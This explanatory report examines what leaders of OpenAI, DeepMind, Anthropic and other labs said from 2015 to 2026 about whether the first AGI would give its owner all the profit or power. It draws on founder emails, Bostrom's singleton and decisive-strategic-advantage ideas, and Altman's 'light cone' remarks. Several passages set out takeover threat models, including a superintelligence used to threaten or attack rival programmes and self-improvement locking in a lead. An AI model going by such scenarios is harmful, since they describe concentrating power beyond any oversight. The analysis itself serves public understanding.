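# What the heads of US and European AI labs have said about the first AGI taking all, 2015 to 2026

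## What does it mean to say that the first AGI takes all?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies in the United States and Europe are trying to build one. Since 2015, their leaders have described what the first AGI would bring its owner, in private emails, investor pitches, essays, interviews and court testimony. Some expected almost unlimited profits, a lead that no rival could close, or control over the world. Others expected several winners, or AI so cheap that nobody would earn much from it. A few doubt that anyone will build an AGI.

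The companies define AGI somewhat differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". For a time the definition also had legal consequences. An October 2025 agreement let Microsoft, an early investor in OpenAI, keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that this included any AGI verified by an independent panel. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the two companies left the contractual definition unchanged in February 2026. In April they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interpreted as the end of the AGI clause.

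Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people, or whole organisations of people, at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2017, first published in 2014) defines it similarly, as an intellect that far outperforms people in almost every field that matters. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters here because a company could sell a system that works as well as a capable employee, but might be able to rule with one that outthinks every government. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time.

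The rest of the vocabulary comes from economics. An outcome is winner-take-all when one competitor gets nearly all the returns or power. In an oligopoly, a few large suppliers share the market and each can earn lasting profits. Commoditization happens when rival products become interchangeable, so that prices fall towards cost and no seller earns much. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) forecasts that AI will become a commoditized market like the electricity grid, with "multiple providers, near-commodity pricing, value captured by users rather than infrastructure operators". Investors have so far bet against commoditization. They valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), and that price is hard to justify unless the company earns large profits for years.

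Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each seller's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal sellers score 2,500, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, gives a score of about 490 for the developers of frontier models in 2025. This score measures who produces models, so it could stay low even if one company collected most of the money. Concentration is much higher when measured by country. Chinese organisations released 48 percent of the frontier models in the paper's sample and American ones 41 percent, and those two shares alone give a score of nearly 4,000. The meaning of the claim that "one" will win therefore depends on whether the one is a company or a state.

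### Four separate claims

To say that the first AGI takes all is to make up to four claims at once:

1. The prize is enormous.
2. One company gets nearly all of it.
3. That company's lead lasts.
4. The winner gains power over others as well as money.

Each can be true while the others are false, but writers on AI often conflate them. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) uses "winner-take-all" for outcomes in which "a small number of dominant players" collect most of the profits, which is an oligopoly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) combines winner-take-all dynamics with an oligopoly of five companies in one passage about political power. The concentration is real in both cases, but the difference between one supplier and five matters to customers who want to switch and to shareholders in the third-place company.

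The size of the prize is a separate question from how it is divided. Suppose customers would pay $10 trillion a year for the work of AGI systems, which cost $2 trillion a year to run. If four sellers split the market evenly and keep prices up, each takes in $2.5 trillion, spends $0.5 trillion and keeps $2 trillion, so the prize is enormous but no company takes all of it. If one company instead has the whole market but a regulator holds its prices at cost plus 5 percent, it takes in $2.1 trillion and keeps $0.1 trillion, a twentieth of what each of the four sellers kept. The other $7.9 trillion of benefit stays with customers.

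Freely available models can push prices down, as a regulator could. If a thief leaks the winner's model, or a rival publishes an equally good open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run), competition pushes the price down towards the $2 trillion it costs to run the systems. The company that built AGI first then earns almost nothing for being first.

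The regulated case has a precedent in natural monopolies, which are markets that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more could, as with water pipes. Governments commonly control prices in such markets. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a 2024 study by RAND, a US research institute, which found relevant features of a natural monopoly in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which AI products run. If RAND is right, the costs that favour a single winner also give governments the standard reason to cap its earnings.

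Being first does not guarantee a lasting lead. Most web users ran Netscape's browser in 1996, and almost none did six years later. In AI, how long a lead lasts depends largely on what rivals can copy. In slides from a talk, Bostrom (2017) suggested, with question marks, that the nearest follower might trail the leader by a couple of years if developers kept their work closed and by a few months if they were open about it. But secrecy may fail. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) bases part of its argument on the judgement that current security cannot stop a state from stealing a model. People who expect a lasting lead therefore usually rely on something stronger than secrecy, above all recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI builds better AI, which might let the leader advance faster than rivals can copy.

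Finally, market share is different from power. Google has handled about 90% of the world's web searches for many years, but it has no army and levies no taxes. A government that used an AGI only for its armed forces could gain a great deal of power without selling anything.

### The idea before the labs

The oldest part of the argument, which doesn't involve companies, comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he reasoned that people could have a capable enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

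Good (1965) gave the argument its well-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Yet he also treated building one as urgent, opening the paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

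Good doesn't mention an owner, a rival or a market in these steps. The first machine matters to him because people would not need to invent anything after it, and his argument works equally well if all of humanity owns the machine. The argument supports the claim that the prize is enormous but doesn't settle the other three claims.

Bostrom supplied the terms for asking who would win. He was using the word "singleton" on a mailing list by November 1998, but was still looking for a good definition. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A breakthrough in AI could lead to a singleton,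 because an agency with a decisive lead "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up".

Bostrom's 2014 book calls that lead a decisive strategic advantage, which *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group, quotes as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". To judge whether any project would get one, Bostrom compares the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it with the gap between the first project and the second. If the change takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second has begun. If it takes decades, many projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead. To estimate the usual gap, the book looks at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, where the runner-up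 trailed by between one and 60 months. Gaps of that length would be decisive in a fast transition but would matter little in a slow one, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on speed, which nobody could measure in 2014.

In a reply to Grace's notes, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Anthropic has since raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing alone, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company spending that much would need a rise of only about 120-fold to reach the same output, though the rest of the world now includes several rivals with budgets of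 a similar size. Grace added an argument that doesn't depend on budgets. All the copies of an AI could together be more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different people would control different copies.

The military version of the idea is also disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first to reach superintelligence might use threats or attacks to stop every other AI programme, making its dominance permanent. In this version the winner uses its power to keep its lead, whereas in the commercial version any power would come from staying ahead. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons for doubt: AI capabilities may improve in steps too small for a one-step lead to give dominance, slow progress in robotics would delay the manufacture of new weapons, and states that feared being dominated would resort to sabotage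 or bombing beforehand. The first reason matters most, but it fails if a single step turns out to be very large.

### The companies and the people

Seven companies come up repeatedly below. Their heads have worked together, funded one another and sued one another. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft co-founded DeepMind.

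| Company | Head | Founded | Changes of ownership and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | 2015, as a nonprofit | For-profit arm from 2019; public benefit corporation since October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | 2010, as DeepMind, in London | Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain team in 2023 |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | 2021, by former OpenAI staff | Listed on the stock market in November 2026 |
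| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 2004, as Facebook | Listed in 2012; Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk | 2023 | Merged with the social network X in 2025 and with SpaceX in 2026 |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella; Mustafa Suleyman joined in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work | 1975 | Listed in 1986 |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | 2023, in Paris | Private; the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025 |

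OpenAI's leaders changed what they said about the prize as the organization's structure changed. It began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). In the restructuring of October 2025, Microsoft received a 27 percent stake. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26 percent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), this allows OpenAI to pursue deals with Amazon and other cloud companies.

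Musk's company has changed its corporate structure fastest. It took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with his rocket company, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). By October, Musk was talking about a further merger with Tesla, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk signals Tesla and SpaceX could merge* (2026).

### How to read a statement

These people have spoken to very different audiences, and a mistake or exaggeration has worse consequences for them with some audiences than with others. A private email goes to a colleague who may already know the facts, and the writer usually expects nobody else to read it. That makes it good evidence of what the founders argued about among themselves. But many of OpenAI's early emails are public only because Musk sued the company, so lawyers on both sides helped choose which ones became public.

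A founder who needs to raise billions from investors has every reason to describe a large prize, though that is not evidence that the prize is small. The law forbids lying to investors about facts but leaves wide room for opinions about the future, and pitches tend to reach the public through leaks, a sentence or two at a time. In a public essay, a lab head controls every word and addresses officials, possible recruits and rivals at once. The penalty for error is embarrassment, often years later. Speakers have less control in interviews, because a questioner can press for an unprepared answer. A striking phrase from a podcast therefore deserves less weight than the same phrase in an essay, unless the speaker repeats it.

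Lying in sworn testimony can be prosecuted as perjury, so witnesses prepare with lawyers and answer narrowly. They often describe events from many years earlier, in a case whose result matters to them. Stock-market filings are the most cautious documents. US investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements in the filings for a new listing, so companies list many ways they might fail, including competition. A chief executive who talks about transforming civilisation in an interview may sign a filing that warns of falling prices, and both may accurately describe what could happen.

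The date of a statement also matters, because some labs came under the rules for listed companies only in 2026. Zuckerberg and Nadella have spoken throughout as heads of listed companies, whose public remarks can lead to shareholder lawsuits. Musk's AI business came under the same rules when SpaceX listed in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI had not listed by then, but the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) expects it to list in 2027.

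## What did OpenAI's founders tell each other about who would control AGI, 2015 to 2018?

For more than three years before OpenAI had much to sell, its founders argued by email about AGI, especially about who would control it. Many of those emails became public through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which accused Altman of deceiving him about OpenAI's nonprofit status. In 2026 a jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

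OpenAI and Musk each chose what to make public. OpenAI released a handful of emails in March 2024 in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024). In December it published a longer post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), with some passages blacked out. Musk's lawyers put other emails into the court record, and in January 2026 OpenAI accused him in *The truth Elon left out* of misrepresenting that record.

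### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get pay like that at a successful start-up. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

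Altman didn't say what Google would do if it built AGI first. His message makes sense only if the first builder gains some power over what happens next, but he didn't say how much or for how long. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he considered the safest version of the future. So the plan was to spread the power of AGI widely, but OpenAI would have to build it first.

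Musk was blunter in February 2016, when he wrote, while approving higher pay for recruits, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him as saying that if DeepMind won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". His claim is about power and assumes a single winner. But Musk was describing a rival he was trying to outbid for staff, and his email quotes nobody who worked there. Three days earlier, he had written that DeepMind's chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years.

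In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk a draft answer for a magazine, in which he argued that many AI agents of roughly equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This resembles Grace's 2014 point about different people controlling different copies, and it implies that nobody should get far ahead.

In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, raised a problem with giving the technology away. If there was a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI. Sutskever's message is one of the few in which a founder named a mechanism that could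 make the first AGI decisive, though he raised it only as a possibility.

### An overwhelming hardware advantage

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that AI mainly needed ideas, which came from top people, and that large computing clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly. He explained that a large cluster used to let a lab run more experiments but not a single larger one, so a university could keep up with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, which he estimated had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. This affects who can win, because rivals have to pay for their own chips even when they can read about the ideas in a paper.

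His memo of 12 July 2017, *The business of building AGI*, turned this into a plan. He argued that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, so faster hardware would make new discoveries possible. He expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, making it 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in all. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment might be large enough to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years.

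OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, while Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. He believed AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware.

In the memo, Sutskever also told OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Google could outspend OpenAI many times over, so he looked for an advantage that Google could not get with money alone. He suggested exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up whose design seemed far ahead of the rest. In the text that OpenAI published, he wrote that with enough funding the founders had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

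Sutskever claimed that OpenAI could buy a lead before AGI existed, and that whoever led when AGI arrived would influence everything afterwards. He didn't argue that AGI would extend the lead. He also didn't estimate what AGI would earn, even though the memo had "business" in its title and the plan would cost up to $10 billion.

Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with three steps: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and then "Government project (when: ??)". If he was right about the last step, a state would end up controlling AGI even if a company built it.

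### The AGI dictatorship

The hardware plan needed more money than donors seemed likely to give, and by the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they couldn't agree on who would run it. In late August Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk notes of a talk with Brockman and Sutskever. The two would accept near-total control by Musk for two or three years if he gave the company enough of his time, but they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

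OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk described milder terms in an email of 13 September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12, or more probably 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". On a board of 16, Musk's four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum.

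Musk's rules for appointing directors made that promise weaker than it looked. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could therefore have kept their four-to-three majority for as long as they liked. The three founders could also have blocked appointments, but that would only have preserved his majority.

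According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Brockman asked in his journal whether OpenAI wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI". But he also listed Musk's fame, resources and good sense of what to work on as advantages.

On 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by himself and Brockman. They said they had been careless about what control of the company would mean for the world, because thinking seriously about success had seemed hubristic. They wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want that control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while saying he hated the job.

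They also explained why it might be hard to take control back from Musk later. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual", and a threat to resign would have little effect. They feared that Musk would then choose to keep his control, whatever he had intended in 2017.

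In the most quoted passage of their email to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one, so it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk himself "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* points out that it is Brockman and Sutskever who attribute the worry about Hassabis to Musk. The email contains no evidence about what Hassabis wanted.

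The argument is entirely about power. It assumes that one company could keep AGI to itself long enough to dictate to everyone else, and none of the three men disputed this. The argument also relies on shares and board seats to restrain the winner, though someone powerful enough to rule the world could presumably ignore a board vote. That weakness matters less if the shares and board seats determine who gives the orders earlier, while the company is still subject to the courts.

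Sutskever and Brockman also questioned Altman's motives. They told him they didn't understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

Musk replied within ten minutes, "Guys, I've had enough," and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He later withdrew the terms they had been discussing. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

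### How little they wrote about money

The few passages about money concern what the founders might get. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman asked in his private notes in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In "Honest Thoughts", he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions. By OpenAI's account, Musk said on a call that he didn't care about equity personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

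None of this amounts to a claim that AGI would have enormous commercial value for its owner. Even if Musk had hoped to get the whole $80 billion from a 50 to 60 percent stake, the company would have needed to be worth only $130 billion to $160 billion, compared with about $800 billion for Google at the time.

These messages may exaggerate how much the founders cared about control rather than profit, because most were sent to Musk. He had donated to OpenAI as a charity, and his correspondents would have been unwise to dwell on the fortune it might make. The selection of documents may also exaggerate the pattern, since the lawsuit centered on who had wanted control of OpenAI. That is a weaker reason for caution, because Musk's side accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves, and his lawyers had every reason to publish an email in which either man predicted vast profits.

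### Everyone except Google

On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading conference, which showed Google well ahead. Musk forwarded it to the other founders within the hour. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that, without immediate and dramatic action, "everyone except for Google will be consigned to irrelevance".

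No other email in the collection states the idea of a single winner so plainly. The evidence for it was poor, because counts of papers measure how much a lab publishes, and Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. Karpathy gave a better argument that night. He told Musk that any lab could copy a published algorithm almost at once, but that an algorithm achieved little without large-scale computing power. OpenAI's open research might therefore be helping Google for free. On this view, the company with the most money wins, and it can also use ideas published by other labs.

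Karpathy proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". According to OpenAI, Musk called this "exactly right" but thought even Tesla had only a small chance of acting as a counterweight. Both men worked for Tesla, which would have gained a leading research team.

Brockman had replied to Musk earlier that evening. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should make clear that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". His point was that a win is worthless if the AGI is unsafe, not that nobody would win. In the same email he asked for custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He also believed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, which would mean that it mattered a great deal who won.

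Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That month Shivon Zilis told him there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could meaningfully slow Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, PC Gamer reports.

In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google, without a dramatic change in execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He added that humanity's future was in the hands of "Demis", a name that OpenAI blacked out when it published the email but that appears in the trial documents. A few days later he wrote that OpenAI "will only get further behind", which goes beyond his January warning. He was predicting a lead that would keep growing and that nobody could close, and he based this on the labs' positions in 2018, not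 on AI that improves itself. His prediction proved wrong within four years, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The promise to stop competing

In April 2018, between those two warnings from Musk, OpenAI published its charter, which turned Brockman's point about a reckless race into a public commitment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

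The promise assumes that there is something like a finishing line, and that the character of the first project to cross it matters more than which project it is. A safe AGI built by somebody else would then achieve most of what OpenAI wanted, while a close race might lead both projects to cut corners. The promise makes much less sense if several labs reach AGI by small steps and then share the market, because a lab that stopped would give up a profitable business and customers would have one fewer lab to choose from.

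The promise to assist a rival also assumes that people can recognise the leader two years in advance. Labs keep their best results secret, and a lab that believes it is ahead will see no rival to assist. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was "value-aligned". Its founders had spent the previous two years describing DeepMind, the obvious candidate, as a possible dictatorship.

The charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". But it says OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. If OpenAI has to stay at the front to have influence, it will find it hard to drop out of the race.

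Investors also had reason to object because a company that stops competing may never pay them back. When Microsoft was preparing to invest in 2019, Amodei, then at OpenAI, put the promise to stop competing at the top of a list of safety demands. According to a New Yorker passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. The account is Amodei's, and he later founded a rival company.

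The promise and the rest of OpenAI's charter remained in place after the company's 2025 restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He wrote only that OpenAI expected it would sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" before going further.

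## How large a prize did OpenAI's leaders describe, and who was to receive it?

The founders wrote little in their emails about what AGI would earn, but in 2019 OpenAI had to tell investors what they would be buying. On 11 March OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that would limit the returns of investors and staff and pass anything above the limit to the nonprofit. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded they expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. That phrase implies at least a hundred times as much value, nearly all of which would go to the nonprofit.

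Three weeks later Brockman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that whoever built AGI could create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's later restructuring. When Brockman spoke, the most valuable companies were worth about $1 trillion each. Two orders of magnitude more would be $100 trillion, which is more than the world produced in 2019.

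Yet Brockman and Sutskever also wrote in March that AGI would have "as broad impact as the computer itself". Computers made several companies extremely rich, but most of the benefit went to the people and businesses that used them. Neither man said how much of AGI's value OpenAI would keep.

### The light cone

In May 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman at an event run by StrictlyVC, her venture capital newsletter, and wrote it up for TechCrunch as "Sam Altman's leap of faith". When she asked how OpenAI would make money, he replied, "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue" (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*). Altman said he had made investors a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, he said that they could laugh, but that he believed it would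 happen.

This was already company policy in March, when Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". The idea follows from the definition of AGI, since finding a profitable business is intellectual work, but it leaves out competition. If three companies own equally good systems, all three can ask their systems how to make a return and then undercut one another. The promise is therefore worth a great deal only if OpenAI is well ahead when it asks.

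OpenAI sought revenue before it had built AGI. In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". By mid-2024, its annualized revenue was $3.4 billion. Merchant accepts that Altman was sincere, but argues that talk of AGI substituted for a business model and that OpenAI used the term most when it was raising money. The timing fits this argument, but a company that sincerely expected AGI to cost billions would also talk about it most when raising money.

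Altman made his largest claim later in the same interview. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, and if it tried, "maybe we could capture the light cone of all future value". He added that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Hedley and colleagues date the remark to 2020, but their footnote cites a recording of the Loizos interview published on 18 May 2019.

The term "light cone" comes from the theory of relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event on Earth today can't affect the nearest star beyond the Sun for about four years. On a diagram with time running upwards and space running across, the region that light from the event can reach forms a widening cone, and the event can never affect anything outside it. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* explains Altman's phrase as referring to all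 of the universe that life from Earth could theoretically affect. Capturing all the value in the light cone would therefore mean owning everything of value, for the rest of time, everywhere that anyone from Earth could go.

Taken literally, the sentence describes an unlimited prize, a single owner and a lead that never ends. Altman hedged it with "if" and "maybe" and didn't explain how it would happen. He was explaining why investors' profits needed a limit, but telling venture capitalists that the profits might be too large for them to keep is also a good sales pitch. He used similar language on another podcast in September 2022, when he spoke of "close to infinite wealth."

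Altman was more modest at a computing conference in San Francisco in February 2020, where he suggested that most of the gains would go to other companies. He recalled that the computer scientist Alan Kay used to berate him because technology companies never thought big enough. By Kay's count, the Xerox PARC laboratory had created $30 trillion of value. Xerox itself earned little from the personal computer, which its laboratory had done much to invent. Altman hoped that OpenAI would enable "300-trillion dollars of value for other companies" and capture "some" of it, according to Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*. He also expected "a handful of companies like OpenAI" to be able to train the largest models.

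### A tax on companies and land

In March 2021 Altman (2021) published *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay on how to share the wealth AI would create. Moore's law is the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman imagined the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades, because AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. He wrote that bargaining power would shift from workers to the owners of companies and land, and that most people would end up worse off without a change in policy.

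He proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay out its proceeds to every citizen over 18. Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and landowners would pay it 2.5 percent of the value of their land in dollars.

Altman estimated that after a decade the payment would be about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. He started with $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land and assumed both would double, for a total of $160 trillion. He then subtracted 15 percent because the tax would lower prices, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 per adult.

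Altman's calculation assumed that company values would grow at their average rate of the past century, so it doesn't depend on AGI, though he said the payment could be much higher if AI sped up growth. The plan doesn't depend on who wins either, because the government would collect from every large company. It would also gradually reduce the original owners' share of each company. If a company issued 2.5 percent in new shares every year, its original owners would hold only half of it after a little under thirty years.

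Altman discussed the essay in early 2022 with William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution. GovAI published the transcript as *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Altman called his own economic and policy predictions "probably bad". Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that people could avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that companies are easy to tax because they have a share price, and that a yacht doesn't compound in value.

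A fund for American citizens would do nothing for everyone else. Asked about poorer countries, Altman said the world would eventually need a global solution. Until then, Gale expected money to flow to the United States and Europe if they were ahead, and the gap with poorer countries to widen. When the economist Phil Trammell asked whether it mattered who developed AI first, Altman answered that it mattered less for short-term issues and much more for long-term ones. He said he spent ten times as much time on that question as on economics, and that it was "really why OpenAI exists".

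In the last question, Andrew Trask asked whether a fully automated company facing healthy competition would charge for its products at all. Altman, with a minute left, said that people would still pay extra for status, exclusivity and good engineering. The question exposed a tension in the essay, because a tax on market value raises money only if companies stay profitable. If competition drives prices down to cost, the public benefits from cheap goods, but the fund collects little beyond the tax on land. The public needs the fund much more if one company keeps its prices high, but that company then has more money to fight the tax.

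### Breaking capitalism

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made these questions less remote. In a Forbes interview published on 3 February 2023, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT*, Altman said that he loved capitalism, but that if AGI "really truly fully happens" he could imagine "all these ways that it breaks capitalism", though he did not list them. He also said that AI was "way too big for one company", that there should be "multiple AGIs" and that no one company should "own the AI universe". He expected a takeoff so gradual that nobody would agree on when AGI had arrived. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'*, contrasted these remarks with Microsoft's $10 billion investment the month before, which sceptics thought was making OpenAI behave more like an ordinary company.

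In a New York Times profile of Altman published eight weeks later, the reporter summarised his grand idea as OpenAI capturing much of the world's wealth by creating AGI and then redistributing that wealth to the people. Altman mentioned figures of $100 billion, $1 trillion and $100 trillion.

Altman's largest figure, $100 trillion, is a thousand times his smallest, $100 billion, so these were hardly estimates. World output in 2023 was about $106 trillion. If he meant yearly income, $100 billion would be about 0.1 percent of that, $1 trillion about 1 percent and $100 trillion nearly all of it. If he meant a stock of wealth, $100 trillion is much less extreme, because the world's households owned about $450 trillion at the time. A company worth $100 trillion at 25 times its yearly profit would earn $4 trillion a year, which is many times the profit of any existing company but just under 4 percent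 of world output.

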